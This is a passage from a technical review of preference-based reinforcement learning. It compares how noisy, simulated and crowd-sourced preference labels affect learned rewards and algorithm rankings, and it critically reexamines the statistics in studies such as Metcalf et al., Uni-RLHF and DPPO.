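The flips also changed the ranking of the older algorithms. MRN, which is designed to learn from few labels, beat PEBBLE with perfect labels on Walker (914 to 877), Quadruped (683 to 620) and Hammer (67% to 37%). Averaged over five flip rates up to 30%, it lost to PEBBLE on all three (537 to 692, 140 to 209 and 6% to 26%). SURF and RUNE, which are also designed to need fewer labels, did worse than PEBBLE under flips too. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of efficiency has made algorithms depend too heavily on good labels. That is plausible, because a wrong label does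 more harm to an algorithm that learns more from each label.

### Learning from fixed sets of labels

RIME keeps collecting new labels as the policy improves. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) studies the harder case of a fixed set of 100 to 500 labelled pairs. Its method, SARA, splits the pairs into a set of preferred segments and a set of rejected ones, and trains a network to summarise each set so that the two summaries differ. It then rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred set, without using the Bradley–Terry model. Because each summary covers a whole set, a single mislabelled segment has little influence on it.

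The table gives average scores over the six tasks in their main comparison, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. DPPO is the method from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*.

| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer, dropping high-loss pairs | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
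| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

When 20% of the labels were flipped, SARA's score did not drop, while Preference Transformer's fell by about ten points. With up to 10% flipped, the two scored practically the same. The labels came from people and probably contained some errors before the experimenters flipped any, so the true error rates were probably higher than those in the table. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% would make 32% of them wrong.

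The evidence for SARA is somewhat weaker than Rajaram and colleagues claim. They report a significant advantage over every rival (p < 0.01), but their test counts each task four times, once per flip rate, as if these were separate tasks. With one average per task, the same test gives p = 0.06 against Preference Transformer. They also point out that one rival, DPPO, lost up to 73% of its score on one task. Its score fell from 108 to 29 at 20% flips, but it scored 55 at 40%. More errors shouldn't improve the score, so part of the fall was probably due to chance variation in training.

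Other recent methods use information besides the preference labels. *TREND* (2025) has three models teach one another and adds a few expert demonstrations, because up to 40% of the labels from models that interpret images can be wrong. It raised success on a drawer-opening task by over 40%, although some of the gain may come from the demonstrations. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) pools the labels of users with similar tastes and reports that its advantage persists at various levels of added noise. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) loses most of its lead over DPPO as the flip rate nears 50%. No method could avoid this, because labels contain no information when half of them are flipped at random.

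### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips are a fairly mild kind of error, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations. Enough correct labels on similar pairs will outweigh them, and RIME's filter can detect them because they differ from those labels.

A labeller might not notice when a robot drags its back foot. They would then mislabel nearly every pair in which the dragging decides the answer, and label the rest correctly. Their overall error rate may be only 10%, but the reward model will learn that dragging a foot is acceptable, and more labels from the same person won't correct this. The wrong labels also won't look suspicious, because they agree with one another.

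*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a definition that covers both cases. It makes the chance of a wrong label a function of the two segments:

$$N(A, B) = P(\text{label is wrong} \mid \text{features of } A \text{ and } B)$$

B-Pref's Mistake labeller is the special case where N is constant. The errors of Stoc and Myopic depend on the rewards in the two segments, but neither labeller can simulate a person overlooking a particular feature, such as a dragging foot.

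Some human labelling errors look more systematic than random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compares human labels for a pen-turning robot hand with the ground-truth reward, and finds that 60% contradict it in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy, but random labels would be wrong only 50% of the time, so 60% would suggest that people were judging something other than the reward. If a dataset had only 100 labels, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, and the 55% could easily be chance.

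### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People may also contradict the summed reward because they don't add up rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they instead judge how good the decisions in a segment were. In one of its examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when the segment ends, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because it has lost no points yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

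The measure they propose is regret, the amount of reward that a segment's decisions throw away. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the segment} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V* is the total reward that a perfect player would collect from a given position onwards. Suppose every step costs one point and two robots start five steps from their goal. One takes two steps towards it and the other takes two steps away. Both earn −2, so a labeller who compares sums is indifferent. The first robot's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller prefers the first robot 98% of the time.

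Knox and colleagues tested which measure describes people's preferences better by teaching 50 crowd workers a delivery game, including what every coin, roadblock and collision was worth, and collecting 1,812 preferences. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model describes the preferences better, but neither model describes them very well. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the label a person chose, although ties limit how low the loss can go.

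Reward functions learned under the regret model also produced near-perfect policies more often than those learned under the summed-reward model when training sets were small, but both models always produced near-perfect policies when training sets were large. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

One reason for that weakness is that adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so a labeller who compares sums would give the same labels. The best policy can still change completely. If the robot loses a point at each step, it should hurry to the goal, but if the constant turns that loss into a gain, it should stay away for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret do not have this problem, at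 least with unlimited data.

The regret model also questionably assumes that people imagine perfect play after the segment ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A labeller who expects perfect driving should prefer the cliff road, but a policy that learns this preference imperfectly may drive off the edge. The researchers found that changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities could change their preferences. Knox co-wrote the paper, which partly corrects his earlier model.

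A label can contradict a hand-written reward without being a mistake. When Cheng and colleagues asked five students to label backflips, nearly 40% of the labels contradicted such a reward. Some of these were surely mistakes, but a student who sensibly preferred a good take-off to a lucky landing would also be counted as wrong. B-Pref's six simulated labellers can't represent that student, because they all start from the rewards earned within the segment.

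### Training people to fit the model

Developers could influence people to give labels that fit the preference model better, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a similar delivery game. They showed some people the summed reward or the regret of each segment and taught others to calculate it. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

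| Intervention | Target | People per group | Labels closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Summed reward | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to another game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
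| Teach it, then switch to another game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward the system is supposed to learn. Teaching is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not apply what they had learned in a new spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the participants were tired. Training also had less room to help, since the untrained group in that game already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed summed reward.

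In the third row, people learned to compare summed rewards and their labels fitted the model better, but the learned reward got worse. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what can be learned from labels based on summed reward, so a better fit is not enough if the model itself is poor.

Changing the question is easy, but its effects are small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes significantly moved people towards regret instead. The results are also less certain than they look, because the significance tests treat every label as a separate observation, although only nine or ten people produced each set of labels in every experiment except the first.

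A more basic objection is that training might change what people say they want, as well as how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check for this because they had taught everyone the reward beforehand, but a developer trying to discover an unknown reward can't check this way.

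## Do simulated labels produce the same behaviour as human labels?

Policies trained on simulated labels usually earn about as much ground-truth reward as policies trained on human labels, though some earn more or less. Two policies that earn similar reward can also behave differently.

### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels on eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap, including labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate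 labels on a few stages of training.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the comparison on nine games. They used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and gave the agent recordings of an expert player to start from. On most games the two kinds of label again gave similar results. These are the main exceptions in the two studies:

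| Study | Task | Better labels | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Ant, a four-legged robot | Human | Instructions put standing upright first |
| Christiano | Enduro | Human | Labellers rewarded progress towards overtaking |
| Christiano | Q*bert | Simulated | Short clips were confusing |
| Ibarz | Beamrider | Human | Labellers probably rewarded useful intermediate steps |
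| Ibarz | Breakout and Pong | Simulated | Labellers valued hitting the ball over scoring |
| Ibarz | Montezuma's Revenge | Simulated | Labellers punished deaths and made some mistakes |

Between 5% and 10% of the human labels in the second study were mistakes, presumably meaning that they contradicted the game's score. To measure the harm, Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to simulated labels. Error rates like the contractors' made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips are ties and few labels contain information about how to score.

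Random mistakes therefore don't explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The instructions may be partly responsible. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout start with hitting the ball, and the contractors in the later study may have received the same ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive.

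In games that require a lot of exploration, the contractors' labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something fruitless. This happened because the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. People might be expected to be most useful in these games, since they can reward promising moves long before any points arrive.

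Labels can also miss details that turn out not to matter. In Q*bert, where the player scores by changing the colour of tiles, the reward model trained on human labels gave scores that did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over a couple of seconds. Over 1,000 steps, however, its scores followed the game's score well.

Both studies ran each human condition only once, so the result on any single task could be chance. One person can also visibly affect the results. Progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

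### A comparison with 2,033 labellers

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple ran a much larger experiment with a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. For each of these three tasks, they trained policies on the ground-truth reward, on simulated labels and on human labels, with ten runs of each. They used a version of PEBBLE with an extra training task that teaches the reward model how the simulated world changes from moment to moment.

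Each preference-trained policy learned from 1,000 labels, which arrived in ten rounds of 100 from training step 10,000 to step 190,000. The policy then trained until step 500,000 without new labels.

In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped the pairs on which "cannot tell" won, at most 27 per round, and sampled 100 labels from the rest. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. The simulated labeller was the error-free kind, which recorded a tie only when both clips earned exactly the same reward.

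The first round is the cleanest comparison. Until then no policy has any information about its task, so everyone judged the same clips, and only the labels differed. The researchers trained a policy on each set of labels for another 20,000 steps and calculated its normalised return. They also trained policies through all ten rounds:

| Normalised return | Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
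| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to step 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after step 190,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels produced better policies than simulated labels on all three tasks after the first round. The two were almost equal over the whole labelling period, but after labelling ended, simulated labels were ahead on every task, with by far the largest gap on standing. On that task, the policies trained on human labels stayed at about 0.6, while those trained on simulated labels nearly matched policies trained on the true reward.

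Metcalf and colleagues conclude that human labels are better at the start of training and simulated labels are better at the end. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The early advantage of human labels appears only in the first-round test, and they don't report how much those results varied between runs, so the difference of 0.05 on running could easily be chance. The score of 1.01 means that after 30,000 steps the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time, not that the robot could run.

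### Agreement with the reward and between people

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulated one on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The mismatches are not necessarily human errors, because the simulated labeller never recorded a tie in this round. Every tie from the crowd therefore counts as a mismatch, even if people did not disagree with the reward.

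Simulated and human labels matched least on the running task, but the difference in return between them was also smallest there. From this, Metcalf and colleagues infer that labels don't have to match closely to produce similar policies. That is plausible, since two labellers can disagree on many close pairs and still convey the same general goal, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

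Agreement among the labellers rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Human-trained policies therefore fell behind soon after the labellers had begun to agree reasonably well, the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement were the problem.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to train only on pairs that people agree about. They took the first-round labels and trained policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random:

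| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task. But the pairs with the most agreement did clearly worse than randomly chosen pairs on standing and walking, and only slightly better on running. This may be because people agree most on obvious pairs, which teach the reward model little about closer ones.

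The three groups overlap a lot, which makes the test less sensitive. Only 173 pairs were usable, so 27 are in both the hundred with the most agreement and the hundred with the least, and a random hundred contains about 58 of the hundred with the most. The test also covers only the first round, when people agreed on very little. Selecting by agreement might work better later in training.

### Do ties explain the early advantage?

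Metcalf and colleagues attribute the success of the first-round human labels to people being able to mark ties. Early in training the robot mostly moves at random, and in many pairs neither clip is better. People could label these pairs as ties, whereas the simulated labeller picked a winner however small the difference in reward.

Other work gives this some support. Christiano and colleagues note that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Quadruped, a labeller that recorded close pairs as ties was more useful than a perfect one.

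But forced choices are not always harmful. Enduro awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the simulated labeller then prefers one of them. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model never learned to predict these preferences, but it did learn about important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

Metcalf and colleagues could easily test this explanation with the labels they already have. They could let the simulated labeller record ties on the same first-round pairs whenever the totals are close, and see whether the human advantage disappears.

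### Why did the human-trained policies fall behind?

The researchers think the late gap arises mainly because people can't tell apart the clips that a nearly competent policy produces. A program that compares exact totals doesn't have this difficulty.

People find similar clips hard to judge. In *S-EPOA* (2024), human labels matched the ground-truth reward less often as the difference in return between two clips shrank. *DAPPER* (2025) set a target behaviour and asked people which of two policies came closer to it. They saw no difference in about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough. So people often seem to notice when they can't tell, if they have a way to say so.

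The usual way of choosing pairs makes this worse. Metcalf and colleagues used it, training several reward models at once and asking about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that such pairs often look identical to people, for example when they differ only by slight changes in a robot's joints. To use human labels, the study had to let people skip difficult pairs and add more randomly chosen ones. An experiment that chooses pairs by disagreement therefore gives simulated labellers an advantage over people.

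But similar clips are a poor explanation for the gap on standing, where it was largest. If people couldn't tell the clips apart, they should have called more ties or disagreed more. Instead, ties became steadily less common, and by the eighth round most pairs had high agreement. The explanation fits walking and running better, because ties became more common again after step 110,000. Metcalf and colleagues seem undecided, writing both that labelling becomes harder as the policy improves and that it appears to become easier.

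For standing, it seems more likely that people agreed on a goal that the ground-truth reward doesn't measure. Standing was the task on which the crowd's labels matched the simulated ones least during training. People might, for example, have preferred a robot that stood still to one that stood slightly taller. A policy that learned this could satisfy the labellers and still score 0.61. The researchers could have tested this by asking people to compare the finished policies, but they used only the ground-truth reward.

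Similar differences appear in *Preference Transformer*. In one pair of clips, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The simulated labeller preferred the clip in which the robot had flipped over but was closer to the goal, while the human preferred the other clip. In another pair, the simulated labeller did not account for a walking robot's fall.

The human labellers were the researchers themselves, and they had written instructions to mark down a robot that fell or walked oddly, even if it had travelled further. Christiano and colleagues likewise told contractors to judge the ant first on whether it stood upright. Such experiments partly compare a set of instructions with a reward function, so the differences they find are not purely between people and programs. A simulated labeller with a better reward function might have given the same labels as the people.

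The end of labelling may also have caused the late gap, which opened at that point. From step 190,000, the policy trained for 310,000 steps without fresh labels to correct the reward model's errors. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited such errors only when the reward model stayed fixed. The simulated labels stopped at the same time, so the human labels must still have produced reward models that were less useful for the rest of training. But a few more rounds of human labels might have closed some of the gap. The experiment can't separate the effect of better behaviour from the effect of having no more labels.

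### How far the result extends

A majority vote of 50 people is much less noisy than one person's label. If each person independently picks the better clip only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. A developer who collects one label per pair should expect noisier labels, and perhaps worse policies. Voting also discards the size of the majority, so a narrow majority and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

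The ten human-labelled runs of each task also appear to have shared their labels. At 50 judgements per pair, 280,000 judgements cover about 5,600 pairs, or roughly one set of 200 pairs per round for each task. Each run used a different sample from that set, so the runs were less independent than if each had its own labellers. Most runs must also have learned at least partly from clips of another run's behaviour. If the runs with simulated labels used their own clips, this could explain some of the late gap.

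Metcalf and colleagues tested only the error-free simulated labeller. A simulated labeller that makes mistakes might resemble people more closely, but probably not if its mistakes are random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* finds that errors tied to particular features of the behaviour can severely harm the performance of a method designed to withstand noise.

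The most important limit is still the use of a single learning method, here on a single robot. According to the paper's abstract, the results justify using simulated labellers to develop preference-learning methods and test their components. But simulated labels could give nearly the right performance for one method and still produce the wrong ranking of several. They could also produce the right ranking while overstating every method's performance.

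Human experiments on this scale remain rare. *LEMUR* (2026) used two human labellers, both authors of the paper, who each gave 200 labels for a running robot. One was told to favour speed, and policies trained on those labels learned long, bounding strides. The other was told to favour calm, low-effort motion, which produced a low crouch. This shows that a few hundred labels can convey a particular style of movement, but the paper presents the experiment only as a test of feasibility with people who know the method.

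### A comparison with ten labels

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares human and simulated labels in a different setting, where the policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Its method, VOTP, starts with ten labelled pairs. It then labels thousands more by using a pretrained video model to measure how similar their clips are to the labelled ones.

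The table gives averages over five runs. For Hopper and Walker, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance, and for the robot-arm tasks the score is the success rate. The last column comes from a separate test with every reward set to zero, where a policy can still learn something by imitating the recordings.

| Task | Simulated labels | Human labels | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings include an expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
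| Walker, no expert | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, recordings include an expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

Compared with having no reward, simulated labels raised the average by 24 points and human labels by 21. The whole difference comes from Walker. On the other five tasks, the average was 75.2 with simulated labels and 75.6 with human ones.

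With expert recordings, Walker performed worse with human labels than with no reward. The labels came from *Preference Transformer*, whose instructions penalised unsteady or abnormal walking. The ground-truth reward counts forward speed, low effort and staying upright, so the labellers may again have been judging something slightly different. With only ten labels, a few unlucky choices could also have caused the poor result.

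The average may overstate how well simulated labels work, because it leaves out a second Hopper dataset. The researchers say that simulated labels, even in large numbers, didn't work on that dataset for the methods they compared. They used human labels instead, and VOTP scored 91.1. It is unclear how general that failure is, since *Preference Transformer* reports good results from simulated labels on the same dataset.

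The robot-arm results are the most useful addition to the earlier evidence. Policies trained on labels from four people with no robotics background succeeded almost exactly as often as those trained on simulated labels. This suggests that using human labels does not have to produce the gap seen in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment. But human labels may have failed in that experiment when people had to judge the policy's behaviour as it improved. Nobody has to do that here, because the policy learns entirely from old recordings.

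## Does the best algorithm for control tasks depend on who did the labelling?

The best algorithm can depend on who did the labelling, but the evidence is limited and most of it comes from one benchmark. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained policies with three algorithms on the same recordings, using labels from paid workers in some runs and simulated labels in others. The leading algorithm changed with the labels on simulated walking robots, but not on maze and robot-hand tasks. Metcalf and colleagues could not test this because they used a single learning method.

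### Labels from 100 paid workers

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45 with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics research. For most tasks, the workers judged 2,000 pairs of clips and could call a tie. They received written rules and five examples in which the researchers explained their own choices. The researchers also mixed in some pairs that they had labelled themselves, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on those pairs.

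In a driving task where a car turns left at a junction, the worked examples and the filter each made the workers more accurate, and in the end their labels matched the experts' 98% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the quality of the labels for other tasks. The rules for the left turn are almost mechanical: a car that arrives beats one that doesn't, a crash loses, and otherwise the faster car wins. Walking robots required more judgement, because workers had to decide whether a gait was normal. The filter also removed labels because they disagreed with the experts, so agreement was bound to rise.

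### The order on walking robots

All three algorithms learn from fixed recordings, after a reward model has scored every step:

- IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values from recorded actions only, and imitates the actions that did better than expected.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for actions that don't appear in the recordings.
- TD3BC combines an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

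Yuan and colleagues paired each algorithm with two reward models. The simple one scores each moment separately. The other, a transformer based on the design in *Preference Transformer*, takes earlier moments into account and weights some moments more than others.

The table shows average ground-truth scores on nine datasets from the physics simulator MuJoCo, covering three robots. A score of 100 is expert performance.

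| Reward model | Labels | IQL | TD3BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simulated | 73.7 | 74.8 | 50.9 |
| Simple | Crowd | 73.3 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Transformer | Simulated | 69.9 | 63.3 | 52.1 |
| Transformer | Crowd | 69.1 | 71.8 | 55.7 |

With the simple reward model, TD3BC narrowly comes first on simulated labels, so a researcher who tested only on those would choose it, but on crowd labels it is 21 points behind IQL. With the transformer, TD3BC moves from second place on simulated labels to first on crowd labels.

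IQL loses less than a point in both cases, and CQL is always last. The order changes because of TD3BC, which loses 23 points with one reward model and gains eight with the other. TD3BC scored 71.8 when the transformer learned from the crowd labels, so those labels can't simply be bad.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer suits human labels because it can pick out key events. This fits their instructions to workers, which were to mark down a robot that slipped or nearly fell, even if it had gone further. But IQL did slightly better with the simple reward model on the same crowd labels, so this can't be the whole explanation.

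### What three training runs can show

Each score is an average over three training runs per dataset. The reported spreads between runs give a rough standard error for the gap between IQL and TD3BC, meaning the typical error from luck in training:

| Reward model and labels | Leader | Lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, simulated | TD3BC | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Simple, crowd | IQL | 21.4 | 5.2 |
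| Transformer, simulated | IQL | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Transformer, crowd | TD3BC | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Both of TD3BC's leads are small enough to be due to chance, and the second depends on a single Hopper dataset, without which IQL would lead by 69.3 to 68.3. So the results don't establish that the ranking of the two algorithms depends on the labels, though they do show that the labels affect the size of the gap. With the simple reward model, TD3BC scored lower on crowd labels than on simulated ones in all nine datasets, which is hard to attribute to chance.

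The reversal is clearer when choosing a reward model for TD3BC. The simple model does better by 11.5 points with simulated labels, but the transformer does better by 19.9 points with crowd labels. Both differences are more than three standard errors. Someone who used simulated labels to choose between the two would therefore pick the model that does worse with this crowd's labels.

Averages also hide failed runs. On one Walker dataset, TD3BC with the simple reward model and crowd labels averaged 74.5 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 59.1. Since even very good policies score about 110 on this dataset, two runs probably scored near 109 and the third near 6. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often runs fail like this.

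More runs would help with that, but not with a bigger gap in the evidence, which is that every run used the same batch of crowd labels. The spread between runs measures how much results vary by chance in training, but does not measure how much they vary with who did the labelling. Measuring that would require labels from a second crowd.

Four of TD3BC's nine published results with the ground-truth reward are identical, including the spread, to results listed for IQL. This looks like a copying error, so the ground-truth scores aren't reliable enough to use as a third ranking.

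### Tasks where the order held

Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison on six maze datasets and nine datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. IQL came first, CQL second and TD3BC third, whichever labels and reward model they used.

A bug in the maze environment makes the maze result less reassuring. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports that the goal in the recordings changes from one attempt to the next, but the test uses a single fixed goal. With the ground-truth reward, fixing the bug lowered IQL's score on one medium maze from 62.0 to 1.5, and CQL overtook IQL on both medium mazes.

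On Adroit's expert recordings of a hand turning a pen, CQL scored −1.4 with the ground-truth reward and 138.3 with simulated labels derived from that reward. The labels can't contain more information than the reward that produced them, but the learned reward has a limited range, which may suit CQL's settings better. If so, any ranking of the algorithms partly reflects how well each one's settings happen to match the scale of the reward.

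### Researchers' labels and crowd labels

Human labellers also differ from one another, and two studies allow a comparison. *Uni-RLHF* and *Preference Transformer* both trained IQL on the same four walking datasets, with a simple reward model and with a transformer. Crowd workers labelled the clips for *Uni-RLHF*, while the researchers did it themselves for *Preference Transformer*.

| Labels | Simple reward model | Transformer |
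|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Crowd | 89.5 | 74.9 |

Who did the labelling changed which reward model did better on only one of the four datasets, a Hopper one, but the difference there was large. The transformer scored 84.5 against the other model's 11.6 with the researchers' labels, and 22.7 against 87.1 with the crowd's. On the other three datasets, the transformer was slightly ahead with both sets of labels. The crowd provided 2,000 labels per dataset, compared with the researchers' 100 to 500, so the number of labels may matter as much as their source.

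Scores on that Hopper dataset are unstable even when the labels stay the same. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* ran the same transformer with IQL on the researchers' 500 labels and got 59.7 instead of 84.5.

### Games and driving

For Atari games and driving, Yuan and colleagues used only one algorithm per domain, CQL for the games and IQL for driving. These results can't show a change of order, but they do compare the labels:

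| Task | Ground-truth reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing (score) | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout (score) | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro (score) | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong (score) | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q*bert (score) | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving on a straight road (success) | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Driving, left turn (success) | 53% | 52% | 70% |
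| Driving among aggressive cars (success) | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Crowd labels were ahead in all five games, but the lead was larger than the spread between runs only in Breakout and Q*bert. In the earlier studies by Christiano, Ibarz and their colleagues, human labels did worse than simulated ones in exactly these two games. The instructions may explain the difference in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors had valued hitting the ball over scoring, whereas Yuan and colleagues told workers to prefer the clip with the higher score. Yuan and colleagues also asked workers to play each game for at least ten minutes first.

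The left-turn task shows how crowd labels can train a better policy than the hand-written reward. That reward sums eight terms, including points for distance travelled and a penalty of 40 for a collision. If a metre is worth one point, a car that drives 50 metres and then crashes scores higher than a car that waits safely behind traffic, so a simulated labeller would prefer the crash. The crowd workers' rules put arriving and not crashing above speed. In one example, the policy trained on the hand-written reward ran into the car in front, while the one trained on crowd labels stopped and waited.

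Yuan and colleagues call the crowd-trained driver more conservative, but its average speed on left turns was slightly higher, so it seems to have been better at choosing when to slow down.

### An algorithm without a reward model

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* introduces DPPO, which its researchers developed at about the same time as DPO. It first trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and uses it to label many more pairs. It then trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones, by maximising this score for each pair:

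$$s = \log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

Here σ⁺ is the preferred clip, σ⁻ is the rejected one, and d is the average distance between the actions in a clip and the actions the policy π would take in the same situations. The constant λ is below 1, which keeps the policy close to the recordings. For example, if the distance to the preferred clip grows from 0.5 to 1.5 and the distance to the rejected one grows from 1.5 to 2.5, the score falls from −0.58 to −0.83 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, the score would stay at −0.31, so the policy could drift away from both clips without lowering the score.

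The paper compares DPPO with two methods that use the transformer reward model, one with IQL and one with CQL. These are the average scores with human labels:

| Tasks | DPPO | Transformer with IQL | Transformer with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Turning a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 |

DPPO and the IQL method performed about as well with simulated labels as with human labels, but the CQL method did much worse. The paper therefore warns against treating the two kinds of labels as interchangeable. The warning is fair, but the ranking of the three methods probably didn't change, since the CQL method was already last on average in every group.

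CQL doesn't consistently behave this way, either. On Yuan and colleagues' walking robots, CQL scored only 3.6 points lower with simulated labels than with crowd labels when it used the transformer, and slightly higher when it used the simple reward model. In their experiments, TD3BC was the algorithm whose scores changed greatly with the labels, but the DPPO paper doesn't test it.

### The pen labels that contradict the reward

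The pen results come from the peculiar labels mentioned earlier, which contradict the ground-truth reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* attributes its method's limited performance on these tasks to the quality of those labels.

Both that paper and the DPPO paper used labels released with *Preference Transformer*. The researchers who released them describe themselves as experts in the tasks, and did their own labelling to avoid noisy labels from crowd workers. If they also labelled the pen clips, inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

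The DPPO paper reports only 100 pairs per dataset. When the datasets are pooled, the labels contradict the reward 57.5% of the time, with a margin of error of seven points, which is still barely distinguishable from chance. Careless labelling could produce a figure near 50%, but only if the labellers guessed on nearly every pair.

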